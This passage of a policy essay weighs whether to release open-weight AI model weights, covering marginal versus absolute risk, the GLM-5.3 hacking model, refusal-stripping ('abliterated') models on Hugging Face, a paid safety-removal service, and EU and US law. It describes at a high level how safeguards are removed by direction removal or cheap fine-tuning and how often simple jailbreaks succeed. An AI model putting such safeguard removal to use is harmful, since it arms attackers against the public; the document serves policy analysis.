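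The trial could overstate or understate the danger of a stripped model today. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial's models date from mid-2025. An attacker can now remove the refusals of an open-weight model comparable to a closed model from December 2025, and that closed model was probably more capable than any in the trial. A trained biologist would be better than a novice at spotting a wrong sequence. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

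The trial shows that a high score on a biology benchmark shouldn't count as proof that a novice could do the lab work. It provides very little evidence about hacking, which requires no lab skills.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Discussions of whether to publish weights often focus on marginal risk, the extra harm expected from a release given what people can already do with other open-weight models, closed models they can jailbreak, and ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI treated marginal risk as more important for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights.

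Considering marginal risk is sensible, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one. But it can justify a long series of releases that no one would have approved together. Suppose experts consider a score of 80 on some test dangerous, and the best public model scores 60. If five developers each publish a model that scores 4 points more than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

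The comparison also depends on guesses about competitors. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in two months may reason that its own release only brings the harm forward by two months. If the rival reasons the same way, both publish, and each can use the other's expected release to justify its own. An absolute limit avoids this circular reasoning, but only for developers that accept one.

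### The case for withholding or delaying weights

Anthropic makes the most detailed case for restricting access to capable hacking models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

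Fasano and colleagues believe GLM-5.3 ended that head start about five months after the announcement. In their tests on known browser flaws, it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they add that defenders can benefit too.

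OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell closed models that compete with open-weight ones. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them with almost no conditions.

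How much delaying a release helps depends on how the developer uses the time. If partners find and repair flaws in widely used software, everyone who installs the repairs is safer, whatever happens to the model later. Spending two more weeks on safety training helps much less, because anyone who has the weights can undo it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

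A developer also can't extend a delay after releasing the weights, because it can't recall them. Developers could in principle release only models whose pretraining data was filtered. The effects of filtering last longer than refusals, but Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering works better for biology than for hacking.

### The case for release

Dombrowski and colleagues, who warn about open-weight models, also list serious benefits, including privacy and personalisation. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' records never go to an AI company, and can adapt the model to its work without asking permission. Open weights also help research. Nearly everything known about refusal directions and safety-critical weights comes from studies of open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations.

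In the United States, competition with China has become a central argument for release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation in September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies will choose the cheaper model whatever its security problems, so the United States should compete seriously in the low-cost market.

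This argument supports having good American open-weight models, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. A company that wants a cheap assistant for customer service doesn't need one that can write exploits. But as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking ability is hard to separate from general programming ability.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on October 6 that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published more than a month earlier. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

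It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is short, and investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used, because a private copy leaves no records with its developer. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This doesn't contradict Lambert's point about GLM-5.3, but it shows that attackers have already used other open-weight models. It is harder to judge how much the model contributed, since competent criminals broke into banks before such tools existed.

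A column in Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable. It argues that governments should focus less on mandatory guardrails and export bans and more on securing computer systems, because everyone will eventually be able to run such a model on a desktop computer. The lag that AISI measured partly supports this forecast, because capabilities reach open-weight models within months, but running the largest ones still takes far more than a desktop. If stronger defences are the answer, though, time to build them is valuable, which is also the best argument for delaying a release. The advice also fits hacking better than biology, because a company can install a software update in a day but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a new virus.

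### What happens after release

People who remove refusals often share the result. In May 2026, Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, up from about 600 in 2024. In November, Stokel-Walker reported in the newsletter Transformer that more than 6,500 models on the site had that label or one of two similar ones in July. This count covers more labels, so the difference between the two doesn't measure growth from May to July.

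Neither figure measures how many people use these models. Many uploads are probably copies of the same few models in different sizes and file formats, and some may hardly work, like the damaged Ministral versions that Russinovich and colleagues downloaded. A model's label also doesn't prove that its refusals are gone. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 model collections on Hugging Face and tested selected modified models with unsafe requests.

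Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break this policy, because people also use such models for fiction, for security research or to avoid unnecessary refusals. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar marketing still available, and the company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

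People close to the subject disagree about hosting models whose refusals have been removed. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the altered model to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose paper introduced direction removal, has mixed feelings about hosting such models.

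Woodward's distinction seems right, given how low the other barriers are. Taking down a stripped model won't stop anyone who can remove the safety training themselves, which a capable person can do for a few dollars. It would stop some people who can download a model but not modify one. How much that matters depends on whether they could do serious damage with it, and the novice trial suggests that few could in biology, at least in 2025.

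Other sellers don't require customers to download anything. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service, launched in September, that offers open-weight models with their refusals already removed. Customers need neither powerful hardware nor technical skill. But they give up some privacy, because their requests go through a company that could keep records. The company could also block accounts or answer to a court, and regulators can hold it responsible.

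### Law and policy

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts developers from some technical documentation requirements if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find, whether or not the weights are open.

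The Act doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include removing the model's refusals. A test of the intact model could therefore look adequate and still miss the safety gap. According to the Act's preamble, though, protective measures may be harder to apply after an open-source release, so regulators especially need early notice of one.

People who modify a model can also become responsible for it under EU rules, but few attacks on refusals would use enough computation for this to apply. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission suggested treating modifiers as providers of a general-purpose model if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning on 100 examples uses a tiny fraction of that. Even the attack that retrained the *Deep Ignorance* models on biology papers processed about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Other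 laws, such as those against computer crime, still apply to what people do with the modified model.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Timing matters more for open weights than for closed models, because problems found after the weights are published can no longer be fixed. Foreign developers do not have to take part, however. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released each model's weights.

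The House chairs' report of November 2026 treats Chinese open-weight models mainly as a problem of dependence. It compares them to Huawei telecommunications equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to replace. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

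The chairs know that refusals offer little protection. They write that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. That is much more than the $2.50 that *Badllama 3* reported for a 70-billion-parameter model, but either amount is trivial for a criminal group or a government.

Their twelve recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative, recording which AI models a product contains, and testing Chinese models systematically. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures could limit hidden dependence on Chinese models and make accidental safety problems easier to trace. They would not stop an attacker outside those systems from downloading a Chinese model, and a successful American alternative would give that attacker another model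 to choose from.
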